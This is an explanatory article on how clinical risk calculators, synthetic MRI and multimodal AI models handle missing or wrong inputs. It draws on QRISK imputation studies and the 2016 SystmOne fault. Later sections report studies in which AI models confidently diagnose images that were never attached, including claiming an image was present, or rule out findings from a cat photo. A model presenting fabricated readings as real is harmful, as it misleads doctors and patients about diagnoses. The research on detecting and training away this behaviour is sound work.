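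The last option is a smaller model that does not use lactate. Developers can build a separate model for every combination of available inputs, but the number of models doubles with each input that can be missing. Hong and colleagues simulated patients with 15 such inputs, which allows 32,768 combinations. Developers also cannot train a separate model for a combination that never occurs in the training data. Hong and colleagues instead use one neural network for all combinations, and they report that it did better than the conventional methods in simulations and in two groups of British patients.

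### Borrowed values

When a tool fills a gap with a patient's earlier result, that result may have been accurate when it was measured but be wrong now. Using yesterday's lactate of 2, for example, assumes that nothing has changed, which is a poor assumption about someone with a worsening infection. Using a height from ten years ago would usually do no harm.

Mixing up units can cause larger errors. A healthy lactate of 1 millimole per litre is the same as 9 milligrams per decilitre. If software fills in a missing lactate with the 9 from a hospital that uses milligrams, and enters it in the invented formula as millimoles, the predicted risk rises from 4.7% to 99.3%. A check for impossible values would not catch this, because a very ill patient can have a lactate of 9 millimoles per litre.

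Two results in the same units may come from different measuring methods. Sun and colleagues list a normal range for carbon dioxide of 35 to 45 in arterial blood and 39 to 55 in venous blood, so a result of 52 is normal for a vein but high for an artery. Software that fills in a missing arterial result with a venous one could make a healthy patient appear to have trouble breathing. Self-reported values are also biased. For example, people tend to understate their weight.

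The filled-in value may also belong to another patient. If a clerk files a blood test under the wrong Maria Garcia, a doctor might notice that the result does not fit her patient. Software that carries values forward will use the result in every calculation until somebody corrects the record.

Software can overestimate a risk when it treats two inputs as independent but both come from the same source. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an infection, and each of two independent signs multiplies the odds by five. One sign raises the chance to 36%, and both together raise it to 74%. If the second sign is missing and the software copies it from the first, it will report a 74% chance when the evidence supports only 36%. The same error could occur with blood pressures from a monitor and the nursing notes, if the nurse copied the monitor's reading.

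### What silent imputation hides

Suppose the woman's screen shows only a risk of 4.7%. The score is low partly because she has no lactate result, and it gives her doctor no reason to order the test. Tomorrow the value is still missing, so the software inserts 1 again and the risk is still 4.7%.

A single risk estimate doesn't show the doctor whether measuring a missing value could change how she treats the patient. If the screen instead showed that lactate was missing, and that the risk would be 5% with a lactate of 1 and 50% with a lactate of 4, she would see that the test could matter. If the missing value could only move the risk from 5% to 6%, it would not be worth a blood draw.

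*Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* (Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for showing a range. The study used records of 359 women from a hospital in Bern and SCORE2, a European calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. One invented patient is a 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure. SCORE2 puts her risk at 11.2% with all her measurements, but at 8.2% when average values replace her blood pressure and cholesterol.

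Two methods that also used her age and body mass index barely helped, giving 8.5% and 7.7%. For a second invented patient, whose full score was 4.3%, plain averages gave 4.0% and the two personalised methods gave 5.3% and 4.9%. The personalised estimates were worse because the second patient was obese but had low blood pressure, which is unusual.

Across the 359 women, reporting a spread of plausible risks worked better than reporting any single estimate. When blood pressure and both cholesterol measurements were missing, inserting averages gave a forecast error of 0.547 on a standard measure, compared with 0.346 for the best method that reported a spread. Error was measured against the score SCORE2 gives when nothing is missing, so these results don't establish which method better predicts who has a heart attack.

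### Why not reject every incomplete record?

Requiring complete data would make many scores useless. In the Duke study of 105,198 hospital stays, seven of the twelve blood tests, including lactate, were missing about 90% of the time. A tool that required a lactate result would have produced no score for most patients, including many whose other results showed they were getting worse.

Family doctors' records have large gaps too. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) studied about 3.9 million English patients eligible for a QRISK score. Fewer than 40% had a recorded cholesterol ratio.

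A strict rule could also do the most harm to people who already get too little care, since Hong and colleagues note that underserved groups may have sparser records. But imputation can harm them too. If a tool treats a missing test as a sign of health, patients who can't get an appointment will appear not to need one.

Assuming that a missing result is normal, as the Phoenix Sepsis Score does, can work well. In the Duke study, filling gaps with normal values combined with the last recorded result worked best for models that used one 12-hour period at a time. More complex models, which followed patients over several periods, did better when they treated the absence of a result as information.

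But good average performance can hide a few large errors. Suppose 97 of 100 untested patients have a lactate of 1 and three have a lactate of 4. The invented score gives all of them a risk of 4.7%, while their true average risk is 6.1%. Evaluating the whole group would show a fairly small error, even though the score gave three patients with a 50% risk an estimate of under 5%.

Imputation is safest when someone will collect the missing data before making an important decision. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends a full QRISK3 assessment for adults whose estimated cardiovascular risk is raised. A practice could use a rough score with some filled-in values to decide whom to invite first. A nurse would then measure blood pressure and cholesterol before anyone discussed treatment.

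### Tests of live imputation

Two studies from Utrecht tested methods that can run while the patient is in the room. The first, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2021), used heart disease data from two groups of patients. It compared inserting the average with joint modelling imputation, which estimates a missing value from the patient's other characteristics and how these vary together in a population.

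| | Average value | Joint modelling | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the score, before conversion to a risk | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance of ranking two patients correctly (c-index) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Overall over- or underestimation | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1 |

A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The personalised method was better on every measure, especially when it used information that was not part of the risk score, but it ranked patients only slightly better.

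In one study, when the imputation model came from a different group of patients, the score still ranked patients by risk about as well, but its risk estimates were less accurate. A hospital that buys a score together with its imputation model should therefore check both on its own patients.

The other Utrecht study, *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2021), examined the filled-in values themselves. Personalised methods had the lowest error overall, but for some inputs they were hardly better than filling in the average. They helped most when a patient had several values missing at once. Their 95% ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time, so the software could have shown doctors a reliable range.

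In one intensive care study, a much cruder method did well. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, used the records of 886 children on ventilators at a San Francisco hospital. They divided each child's stay into four-hour periods and filled all the gaps to make a complete dataset. They then deleted values in different patterns to make 300 incomplete datasets, so that they could compare each filled-in value with the one they had deleted. They also tested how well models predicted later blood pressure and whether a child could come off the ventilator.

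Carrying the last value forward gave the most accurate replacements. It reduced the squared error by 0.41, on a scale where inserting the average should produce an error of roughly 1, while an elaborate method that combined many decision trees reduced it by 0.33. Carrying the last value forward also generally gave the best predictions of the children's outcomes, but only by about 1% on average. The amount of missing data mattered more than the reason it was missing.

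The test somewhat favoured using the last value, because the researchers had filled some of the original gaps with neighbouring values, which made the children look more stable than they were. The last value still did best when they checked only the values that nurses and laboratories had actually recorded. The setting is a more important limit, because intensive care staff measure many things every few hours, and again when they suspect a change, while in general practice the last value may be several years old.

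In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections in 30,862 episodes in which patients at Leuven's university hospitals in Belgium had a tube in a large vein. The best method was to fill each gap with a fixed value and add indicators marking which values were missing. Its models ranked a patient who developed an infection above one who did not up to 78.2% of the time. Combining the indicators with a more sophisticated method raised the best figure only to 78.3%.

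The data came from one hospital group over two years, so doctors' habits had little time to change between the training and test records. Gao and colleagues warn that such changes could make the indicators unreliable.

### Using the same method from start to finish

Data can be missing when developers build a model, when they test it, and when clinics use it. Many teams handle missing data differently at each stage, so a model's test results can be better or worse than its performance in the clinic.

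When researchers build a model with multiple imputation, they should normally use the patient's outcome to help fill in missing values. If they fill in lactate values without regard to who died, the filled-in values will be less strongly related to death than real ones, and the model will give lactate too little weight. But a doctor using the finished model doesn't know who will die, so the live software can't use that outcome to fill in missing values.

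*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) examined this problem with simulated patients and intensive care records. Its results support the usual advice to include the outcome in the imputation if the clinic will always have complete data. If the clinic will have to fill gaps, leaving the outcome out from the start worked better. Simple regression imputation then predicted about as well as multiple imputation, and it is much easier for clinics to run. Missing-value indicators often helped, but could do harm when the chance of a missing value depended on the outcome.

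That study assumed that the reasons for missing data stayed the same throughout, but Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) let them change in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*. They simulated 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, with 100,000 patients for building the model and another 100,000 for testing it. One of the two inputs was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. They also used records of lung surgery in Manchester and Liverpool to predict death within 90 days.

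The researchers checked whether each combination of methods let the model perform as well as it could in the clinic, and whether testing measured that performance accurately. If the clinic will require complete data, they recommend building and testing the model with multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If the clinic will fill in missing values, they recommend using the clinic's method for both building and testing. For example, when the clinic filled gaps with averages, building the model with any other method made its risk estimates less accurate, and testing it with any other method gave misleading results.

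Researchers often take the shortcut of testing a model only on patients with complete records. The published accuracy then describes patients who had every test, but the clinic also applies the model to many who did not. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, no method of filling gaps in the test data, including the recommended ones, accurately estimated how the model would perform with complete data.

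Hong and colleagues report that QRISK3's developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, while the calculator replaces missing values with averages. The simulations suggest that, with this mismatch, its risk estimates may be less accurate for patients with missing values than for those with complete data, though they can't show by how much.

### When doctors change what they test

A model that uses missingness as a predictor relies on doctors' testing habits. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of cholesterol in general practice. A doctor may not measure it because the patient seems at low risk. A model trained on those records learns that a patient with no result is likely to do well, perhaps better than a patient with a good result.

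Once doctors start using the model, they learn that cholesterol affects the score and begin testing people they would previously have left untested. This changes the mix of patients in both the tested and untested groups. A missing result therefore no longer means what it used to, although the software and the formula are unchanged.

Groenwold illustrated this with 20,000 simulated patients, of whom about 34% developed the disease. One input was missing for half of the patients, mostly those at lower risk, and about 20% of that half developed the disease. He built models with four methods and applied the models to another 20,000 patients under different testing habits.

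No method was best in every situation. Models with a missing-value indicator did better than a model that had the true value for everyone, as long as testing habits stayed the same. This was possible because the decision to test also reflected a second risk factor that none of the models included. When every patient had the test, the models with the indicator gave inaccurate risks. When the test was missing for a random half of patients, they became poor at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and multiple imputation seemed to do better.

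If 34% of all patients and 20% of the untested half developed the disease, about 48% of the tested half did. A model trained on test results from only this higher-risk group will tend to overestimate the risk of healthier people who are now tested too. If a shortage of test tubes instead forced doctors to skip tests for sick patients, the model could underestimate their risk, because the untested patients in its training data were healthier.

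This was one artificial dataset with a single measured input, so the sizes of the errors are weak evidence about real clinics. The mechanism is still plausible. Groenwold points out that doctors' habits may stay the same if the software works in the background and they never learn which inputs it uses. But a doctor who doesn't know that a value is missing can't decide to order the test. A tool that tells doctors which values are missing should therefore not rely on the pattern of missing values staying the same.

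### What QRISK calculators do with a blank

The form on the QRISK website lets users leave cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, height and weight blank, but it does not show what the calculator will use instead. According to Pate and colleagues, the calculator uses the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

*Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* gives a fuller list. The study tested QRISK3 on women who had recently given birth, and handled missing data as the algorithm does in use. It differs slightly from Pate and colleagues on the averages, which it based on age and sex alone.

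| Missing from the record | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, body mass index or cholesterol ratio | An average for the patient's age and sex |
| Smoking status | Non-smoker |
| Ethnicity | White |
| Deprivation of the local area | The median |
| Any entry for a disease, such as diabetes | The patient does not have it |

Assuming that a patient is a healthy non-smoker can lower their risk score but can't raise it. Some of these assumptions are hard to avoid, since doctors don't record every disease that a patient lacks. But if smoking status is missing, the receptionist could ask the patient.

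QRISK3 also uses the variability of a patient's blood pressure, measured as the standard deviation of repeated readings. Primary Care IT, which supplies a QRISK3 calculator for the EMIS records system, says in *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS* that a blank value for this measure counts as 0, as if the patient's blood pressure never changed. Among patients with recorded values in the study by Pate and colleagues, the average standard deviation was about 9.5 for women and 10 for men.

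The EMIS calculator therefore offers two buttons. One sets the variability to 0, and the other estimates it from readings over the past five years and always gives a higher score. The screen shows how the software made the estimate, but EMIS does not save this explanation, so Primary Care IT suggests that doctors paste it into the notes. If a doctor forgets, the record will not show which button produced the score.

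The help page also describes the figure as "precise" when there are only one or two readings. Variability can't be measured from one reading, and two give only a very rough estimate.

NHS Health Check notes that England's midlife health checks similarly have no code for recording a "limited" score, one calculated without QRISK3's newer inputs. The guidance relies on the family doctor's software to calculate a full score once the missing details reach the patient's record. It also warns that limited scores could widen health inequalities, since they ignore conditions such as severe mental illness.

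Pate and colleagues also compared two versions of their most detailed model, one that filled gaps with average values and one that used plausible individual values. They looked at men to whom a model like QRISK2 gave a risk of 9% to 10%, just under the level at which English doctors consider cholesterol-lowering statins. In the version with averages, 95% of these men had a risk between 5.1% and 13.7%. With individual values, the range widened to between 4.6% and 15.8%.

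Most of the spread therefore came from other differences between the models, mainly whether they accounted for the long-term fall in heart disease. Using averages in place of missing measurements hid a smaller part of the spread. Pate and colleagues still call this smaller part avoidable, because a nurse can remove it by taking the measurements.

### Was imputation to blame for the 2016 fault?

The best-documented failure of a QRISK calculator was the QRISK2 fault in the SystmOne records system. The MHRA found "code mapping errors", meaning the software mistranslated the codes in patients' records when it filled in the calculator. The official notices do not attribute the fault to imputation. The formula was sound, and NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) confirms that QRISK2 calculators in other systems were unaffected.

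The two kinds of fault can look much the same to a doctor, though. If software fails to recognise a patient's diabetes code and assumes that no recognised code means no diabetes, it scores the patient as if they didn't have the disease. The notices do not list the codes involved, so we cannot tell whether this happened in 2016. Missed diseases could not explain every error, because some scores were too high.

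TPP, the supplier, disabled the tool on the MHRA's instructions. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* describes the message that doctors saw, which directed them to an online version. In effect, the software rejected every patient and routed them all to another calculator. This was inconvenient but prevented new wrong scores while TPP corrected the code mappings, though the old wrong scores stayed in patients' records.

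The cleanup took much longer. In a June 2016 letter to practices, which Pulse printed as *In full*, David Geddes of NHS England estimated that an average practice might have to review up to about 100 patients. The typical change in score was fairly small, and the main danger was to patients whose score crossed a treatment threshold. The first priority was people not taking statins whose score had changed from under 20% to 20% or more.

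Some patients had the opposite problem. They had started statins because their score was above 10%, but their new score was below that. Nobody could tell whether they had needed the drug, because it had lowered the cholesterol used in the new calculation. Geddes passed on advice that doctors should explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between continuing statins and trying a period without them.

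In 2017, NHS England ran an eight-month programme that used money from TPP to pay practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed. Claims for all of the roughly 260,000 patients in TPP's estimate would have come to about £1.7 million. A clinic that had to switch off its calculator today would need a backup other than the QRISK website, which now states that health professionals should not use it for direct patient care.

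## What happens when software stands in for a missing image?

Software can fill in a missing scan much as a risk calculator fills in a missing cholesterol ratio. This is often needed in brain MRI because one examination usually consists of several sequences, or scans of the same head with different machine settings. Common sequences are T1, T2 and FLAIR, plus a second T1 scan after an injection of contrast agent. The agent leaks out of abnormal blood vessels, so many tumours appear bright. A patient may miss the contrast scan because of kidney disease, or because they couldn't lie still any longer.

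### Making the missing scan from the others

To build a generator, developers start with patients who had all four scans. They train a neural network to produce the contrast scan from the other three, repeatedly adjusting the network to make its output more like the real scan. The trained network can then produce the contrast scan for a new patient who has only the other three. Some methods add a second network, called a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated scans from real ones and so pushes the first network to produce realistic scans.

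The drawing depends only on the patient's three real scans and on what the network learned from other people. If D is the disease, X the real scans and S the synthetic one, then

P(D | X, S) = P(D | X)

A synthetic fourth scan is generated from the three real ones, so a reader who already made perfect use of those would learn nothing from it. Suppose 100 patients have practically identical scans on the first three sequences, and 30 of them have a tumour that would light up with contrast. The three scans don't show which 30. If the network draws a bright spot for everyone, it adds a false tumour to 70 images. If it draws none, it leaves out 30 real ones, and if it draws a faint average, all 100 images are wrong.

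Any information a synthetic scan contains about the patient was already in the three real scans. It can still help, because readers don't make perfect use of the real scans. It might make a faint pattern in them easier to see, or allow a program that requires four scans to run.

### Models that accept any subset

Developers can instead train the diagnostic model to work with whatever scans are available. They remove scans at random during training so that the model is trained on different combinations. Four MRI sequences give 15 possible combinations of one or more scans. A simple design processes each scan separately and averages the results for those present. Hong and colleagues' single network for incomplete health records serves the same purpose.

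For the 100 patients above, a good subset model would report a 30% chance of a tumour that lights up. A system that generates one contrast scan and passes it to a four-scan model would probably report something near 0% or 100%, because the four-scan model treats the generated scan as a measurement. The system could instead generate many plausible scans and average the predictions, as multiple imputation does with blood tests, and this would bring the result back towards 30%.

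A subset model never generates a missing scan, but it can still produce a result without flagging that a scan is missing, so its report needs to list the scans it used. Developers also need to publish its accuracy for each combination of scans, since a good average over all 15 could hide poor results for patients without a contrast scan.

### Adding and removing tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early warning about synthetic scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They used simulated brain scans to train networks to turn FLAIR images into T1 images. They compared three methods, training each 11 times and varying the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100%.

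The most worrying method was CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched sets of images. Its discriminator checks only whether a generated image looks like it belongs in the T1 set. If no image in that set has a tumour, a generated image with one looks out of place, so the network learns to remove tumours. If every image in the set has a tumour, the network learns to add them. In a test on 300 new images, a separate classifier labelled more of them as showing a tumour when more of the T1 set had tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the change is also clearly visible in the published images.

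As a safeguard, CycleGAN requires a second network to turn the generated image back into the original, which should preserve the tumour. However, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, explains that the first network can hide features of the original inside the generated image. The second network can then recover a tumour that a doctor looking at the generated image would not see.

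The simplest of the three methods used matched pairs and only minimised the difference between each generated image and the real scan. It showed the least bias, but it also failed on tumours when its training images contained none. A generator could fail similarly on any disease too rare to appear in its training data.

Cohen and colleagues called their example a caricature, and newer generators may preserve tumours much better than those of 2018. They advised against letting doctors interpret translated images directly without tools to verify the translation, but did not object to using such images to train other software.

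### A good likeness can still be wrong

Developers often judge synthetic scans by how closely they resemble real ones, for example by the average error per pixel. This measure can hide the loss of a small tumour. In an image of 240 by 240 pixels, a tumour of 12 by 12 pixels covers 0.25% of the area. If a generator replaces the tumour with healthy tissue, so that each of those pixels is off by 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and gets every other pixel right, the average error is only 0.001. A second generator that keeps the tumour but makes every pixel 0.02 too bright has an average error 20 times as large, so a developer choosing by this score would pick the generator that erased the tumour.

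Whole-image scores can also miss differences between versions of the same generator. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) used CycleGAN to make synthetic MRI scans of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. The synthetic tumours had weaker contrast than real ones. When the team retrained the generator with identical settings, the tumours' appearance changed by an amount they considered unacceptable. A hospital would therefore have to test each retrained version.

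A more useful test checks whether the synthetic scan works for its intended purpose. If the purpose is segmentation (outlining the tumour), developers can compare the outlines from synthetic and real scans. For diagnosis, they can compare radiologists' readings. Either test should include a group with only the three real scans, because a synthetic scan that does no better than leaving the scan out has no benefit to weigh against its risks. If the purpose is measurement, a correct diagnosis isn't enough. In some of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the classifier gave the right answer for every version of an image even though the tumour had visibly shrunk or grown.

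### When a synthetic scan is defensible

Suppose a hospital tracks the size of a patient's brain tumour with a program that needs four MRI sequences, and at one visit the T2 scan is unusable. The hospital could generate a synthetic T2 scan for the program alone and label the resulting tumour volume as partly based on synthetic data, while the radiologist reads only the real scans. This is reasonable if the developer has shown that such volumes agree with those from complete examinations. If the volume looks odd, the hospital can repeat the scan.

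Filing a synthetic contrast scan among the real ones under the usual name is much harder to defend. A radiologist who sees no bright spot on it may rule out a tumour, and the next doctor may not order a contrast scan because the record appears to contain one. Labelling the scan as synthetic helps only if the label stays with the image when the hospital sends it elsewhere. If the doctor ordered the examination to find out whether a lesion takes up contrast, even a well-labelled synthetic scan can't show that.

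### Diagnoses from images that never arrived

General multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can answer questions about a missing image as if they had seen it, without generating a replacement. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, named this the mirage effect and measured it with 200 questions about images they never attached, such as one asking what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. The questions covered 20 subjects, only some of them medical.

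The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions researchers often add in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times for each kind. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and the common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

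In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested newer model versions with 12 different patient descriptions. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed format that allowed a blank answer. Vohra sent each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often the models named a diagnosis, averaged over the 12 descriptions.

| | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
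|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 52% | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Claude's average was low, but in one case, when the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a skin mole, it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused every time. GPT-5.4 gave much the same answers with either word. A hospital that tested Claude with only one of the two words could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about its safety.

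Melanoma is more common in older white men, and Vohra notes that the study can't separate prejudice from reasonable knowledge of disease prevalence. Either way, the model acted somewhat like a QRISK calculator filling in the average for a person's age, sex and ethnicity, but it presented the result as a diagnosis from an image.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A doctor reading the explanation would notice the problem, but the warning would be lost if software copied only the diagnosis field into a record. The format also had a field for whether an image was present, which Claude set to "true" in all 100 responses.

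The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so they don't show that models improved between versions. Vohra's fixed format also meant that Claude ran without its extended reasoning, which might have changed its answers.

### High scores without looking

A model can do well on a test of medical images while making little use of them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) broke down accuracy on 7,706 questions by what the model received. MedGemma 27B got about 44% right from the question and answer options alone and 48% with the image added. Qwen3.5 27B, a general model, rose from about 57% to 68%. A smaller model that received no images scored 53.75%. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses a similar design for Polish medical examinations and also concludes that models underuse the images.

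Asadi and colleagues report that, without images, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, getting 37.9% right without images and 77.8% with them. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% right.

Researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model can't read X-rays, so it relied on patterns it had learned in how people write the questions, which would be useless for a real patient.

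### What models do with the wrong picture

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems whose weights anyone can download. For 1,852 of the test questions, the system had to state whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. The researchers then asked the same questions with no X-ray, or with a photograph of a cat in its place.

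| | No image | Photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined every question | Declined 86% and answered "no" to the rest |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Answered "yes" 30.5% of the time | Answered only "no" |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Answered "yes" 8.1% of the time | Answered only "no" |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Answered "yes" 1.6% of the time | Kept 87% of its correct answers |

A model that answers "no" when shown a photograph of a cat instead of the patient's X-ray is ruling out a finding without evidence. About 60% of these questions concerned a finding that was present in the X-ray, so most "no" answers would be misses. Another medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, whatever image it received.

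Gemma's refusals are encouraging, but how often it refused depended on the kind of wrong image. It declined only 45% of the questions when the image was random noise. The researchers also swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma still gave their original answer, now wrong, in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. The same error could occur in a clinic if someone attached the wrong patient's X-ray, and the image would look like any ordinary X-ray.

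### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain the mirage effect as a form of imputation. As with the blank mammogram, nothing in ordinary training covers this case, and they suggest that the model in effect averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) ≈ the sum, over possible images, of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

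People tend to photograph and ask about abnormalities, so an image the model makes up will probably show disease, which would explain all the melanomas. Training also does little to discourage a model from ignoring images if it can usually guess the answer from the question.

To address this, the researchers added examples of blank and wrong images to the training data. They trained ten downloadable models on questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and ordinary documents. The questions were paired with the right image, a blank, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and the correct response to the last three was to decline. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. Afterwards, the range was 3% to 18%. The true rates are probably lower, because people who checked a sample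 agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's verdicts that a model had answered this way.

The results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show what remained. They are averages over four training runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
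| Refusal of a valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated the failure on blank images, which ordinary software can detect anyway. It helped much less with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Comparing the patient's name and date of birth with the file header is likely to work better in those cases. The training also made the model reject more good images, and the rejection rate for these ranged from 3.5% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random starting point.

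Training only on valid images raised the mirage rate to 96%. Adding blank images to the training set taught the model to decline blanks, but it still answered about 92% of the questions paired with a wrong image. A developer who tested only with blank images would have missed this failure.

### MedQ-Deg: accuracy and confidence on poor images

A blurred or noisy image is a harder case than a missing one, because it still contains some information. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 multimodal models on 24,894 questions about seven kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. They damaged the images in 18 ways, such as adding noise or simulating movement. For each type of damage, three radiologists set a mild level that left the diagnostic features intact and a severe level that made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

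| Accuracy | Clean | Mild damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.6% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 54.9% | 53.1% | 49.2% |

Mild damage made little difference. Severe damage lowered the 40 models' accuracy by between 3 and 9 percentage points, which is a real loss, but the paper overstates it by calling it a "collapse". Faults specific to medical scanners, such as the streaks in a CT scan made from too few X-ray angles, did more harm than changes in brightness. The models may have kept some of their accuracy because they didn't need the image. The radiologists removed questions that were obviously answerable from the text, but Asadi and colleagues found that people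 can't spot all such questions. One of the three sources for these questions was also the set on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images.

The researchers measured confidence by asking each question ten times and scoring how consistent the answers were. Ten identical answers scored 1 and an even spread across the options scored 0. With four options, a nine-to-one split between two answers scores about 0.77. The score is usually lower than the share of votes for the most common answer, so this method is slightly less likely to find overconfidence. Every model's average confidence still exceeded its accuracy, and the gap widened as the images got worse. A confidence threshold would therefore let through a growing share of wrong answers.

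MedQ-Deg doesn't test whether a model would decline an unreadable image. The radiologists removed unusable images, and the prompt required a single-letter answer. The scoring counted any reply without a letter as wrong, which would include a sensible request for a better scan.

### Newer models and clinical products

Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests, so the rates for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 may not hold for their successors. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested several later models, this time supplying the images. They gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Doctors passed only 47 of the 224 answers (21%), and the failing answers expressed no uncertainty. The pass rate is a poor guide to everyday accuracy because the team chose cases it expected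 the models to fail. But the results suggest that newer models can still misread an image without warning the user.

*Trick-or-Treat* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 to describe clinical photographs. Another model compares each description with what the photograph shows, and records invented and missed abnormalities separately. Tests with missing images would benefit from the same separation, because an invented melanoma and a false all-clear harm patients in different ways. A third category for declining to answer would also help.

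None of these studies measured how often a clinical product reports on an image it never received. Most researchers sent questions straight to a model, and Sharma and colleagues used the public chat services. A hospital product can include code that counts the attached files and stops if there are none. The model's tendency to invent an image would then rarely matter. The risk is greater for a patient who uses a chatbot directly and doesn't notice that a photograph failed to upload. It is also greater when one AI program passes a case to another, because the image can get lost while the patient's description still arrives. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart-imaging models in which a supervising program compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. This and other cross-checks reduced the combined system's mirage rate to zero, although the individual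 models still produced mirages.

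## How should studies count the cases a tool did not read?

When a tool gives no answer, researchers have to decide how to score the case. MedQ-Deg, a test of damaged medical images, counted a request for a better scan as a wrong answer. In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated their main accuracy figures without the 33 patients whose photographs the program rejected. Either choice can be reasonable, but the first measures accuracy across all cases, while the second measures it only across the cases the tool read.

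Suppose a tool reads the images of 900 people, 90 of whom have a disease, and finds 81 of the 90, so its published sensitivity is 90%. It rejects the images of another 100 people. The table shows the sensitivity across all 1,000.

| Rejected people who have the disease | Nobody finds their disease | The tool has to answer and finds half | An examination finds them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 90% |
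| 10 | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| 40 | 62% | 78% | 93% |

The published 90% is a worse guide to the whole group when more of the rejected people have the disease and when their images are harder to read. If the rejected images were as easy as the rest, a tool forced to read them would find 90% of the disease there too, and leaving them out would not inflate the figure. But tools mostly reject images that are blurred, incomplete or confusing, so they would probably find a smaller share of the disease in those images.

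### Recounting the IDx-DR trial

We can do the same calculation for the IDx-DR trial, because expert photographers took a separate, wider set of photographs for the reference grading. That grading showed that 10 of the 33 rejected patients had more than mild retinopathy and 23 did not.

| How the count treats the 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 173/198 (87.4%) | 556/621 (89.5%) |
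| Refers them all | 183/208 (88.0%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |
| Sends them all home | 173/208 (83.2%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |
| Scores every rejection as an error | 173/208 (83.2%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |

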